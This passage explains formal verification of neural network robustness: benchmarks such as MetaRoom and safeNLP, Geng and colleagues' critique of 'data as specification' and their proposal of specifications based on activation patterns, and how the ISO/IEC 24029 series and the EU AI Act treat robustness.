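A proof also doesn't show that the property describes the right set of changes. If the set includes changes that alter the true class, a proof can guarantee that the network keeps its prediction when the correct class has changed. The network may also fail on changes that users consider harmless if the set is too narrow to include them. For example, a proof for 8/255 doesn't cover a rotated photograph, because rotation changes many pixel values by far more.

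Verifiers can handle other kinds of change if they can be described as ranges of numbers. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a robot's camera moves slightly while it looks at an indoor object. The benchmark gives the lowest and highest value each pixel can take during the movement, and the verifier has to cover every combination of values within those ranges. To keep the problems manageable, the benchmark uses movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, which are much smaller than those a robot's camera makes in normal use.

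In another benchmark, one neural network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits and a second network classifies them. The verifier treats the two as one network and can prove that the classification is right for every image the generator produces within a certain range. Checking whether those images resemble real slanted handwriting requires samples of handwriting.

The safeNLP benchmark uses sentences, such as questions to a chatbot about whether it is a robot. Researchers produced variants of each sentence that were meant to keep its meaning, converted them to lists of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing them. The verifier must prove that every point in the box receives the same class. This relies on two judgements made before the proof. The first is that the variants keep the original meaning, since otherwise some have the wrong label. The second is that the other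 points in the box also deserve that label, although many may correspond to no sentence.

### Test items as the specification

Geng and colleagues object to defining correct behaviour by small regions around labelled examples. They call this practice "data as specification" and argue that it overfits, because a network can satisfy the specification around every known example while its behaviour elsewhere remains unverified. Making the regions larger doesn't solve this. In one of their examples, a change of 0.2 per pixel value makes the network classify a training image of the digit 1 as an 8, so any provable region around that image must be smaller than 0.2. A test image of another 1, which the network classifies correctly, lies further away and so falls outside the region. In their experiments, provable regions around the MNIST training images contained none of the test images.

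Some specifications, such as those for ACAS Xu, don't need labelled examples. One ACAS Xu property requires that the network not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers can write this rule because the network's five inputs are quantities such as distance and speed. Geng and colleagues point out that writing a similar rule for pixels would be no easier than programming an image classifier by hand.

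They propose to base the specification on the network's internal activations instead. Images of the same class tend to activate many of the same ReLUs, even if their pixels differ greatly. For each digit, they count how often each ReLU is active on the training images with that label. With a threshold of 99%, the digit's activation pattern requires a ReLU to be active if it is active for at least 99% of those images, requires it to be inactive if it is active for at most 1%, and leaves the other ReLUs unconstrained. A verifier can then try to prove that the network assigns the digit to every input that fits its pattern, and that no input fits the patterns of two digits.

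Lowering the threshold reduces the number of images that fit a wrong pattern, but also the number that fit the right one. With a threshold of 100%, 9,749 of the 10,000 MNIST test images fit the pattern for their labelled digit, but 208 also fit the pattern for a different digit. At 99%, the counts fall to 7,815 and 24. At 90%, no image fits a wrong pattern, but only about 8% fit the right one. Geng and colleagues report that verifiable patterns cover up to 84% of the test images, compared with 0% for regions around training images. On CIFAR-10, they could prove limits up to ten times larger by requiring both a small change and the right pattern.

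The patterns improve coverage but still depend on labels. The researchers collect each pattern from images with the same training label. If many tigers carry the label "tiger cat", their activations help define the "tiger cat" pattern, and a verifier may then prove that the network always repeats the mistake. Nobody can tell from a list of active ReLUs whether every image that fits it shows the right object, and a retrained network needs new patterns. The proof establishes that the network treats similar activations consistently, which is weaker than establishing that it classifies the images correctly.

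Patterns can still help people find suspicious labels. One MNIST test image is labeled 7 but fits the verified pattern for 1, and Geng and colleagues present it as an example of imperfect data. As with other automatic methods for finding label errors, someone has to look at the image to decide whether the label or the network is wrong.

### Technical standards and the EU AI Act

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a technical report that surveys existing methods and sets no requirements. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), a full standard released in July 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties, including stability. In its introduction, ISO/IEC distinguishes proving that a system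 keeps its level of performance under varying conditions from demonstrating it, for which statistical analysis is enough.

Part 3 will cover statistical methods, which the ISO/IEC draft describes as a complement to the formal methods of Part 2. Under the series, the evidence therefore depends on the claim, with proofs for properties that must hold throughout a set and statistics for performance over a range of conditions. Finland's standards body took comments on the draft until 6 April 2026. Companies do not have to follow any of the three parts unless a law or contract requires it.

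The European Union's AI Act is binding but much less specific. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as many medical devices, to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. In the instructions for use, providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and measures to achieve this can include backup systems. Where appropriate, they must also have protection against adversarial examples. The article doesn't name a limit such as 8/255, set a minimum robust accuracy or require a proof. It asks the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

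A provider who states an accuracy under Article 15 will normally have measured it against recorded labels. Article 10 partly addresses errors in these labels by requiring test data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible", but it doesn't say how to settle a label when experts disagree. A system that follows a European standard formally recognised for the Act is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2023* (2023) is the European edition of Part 1, but it is a technical report and contains no requirements for providers to comply with.

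The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.
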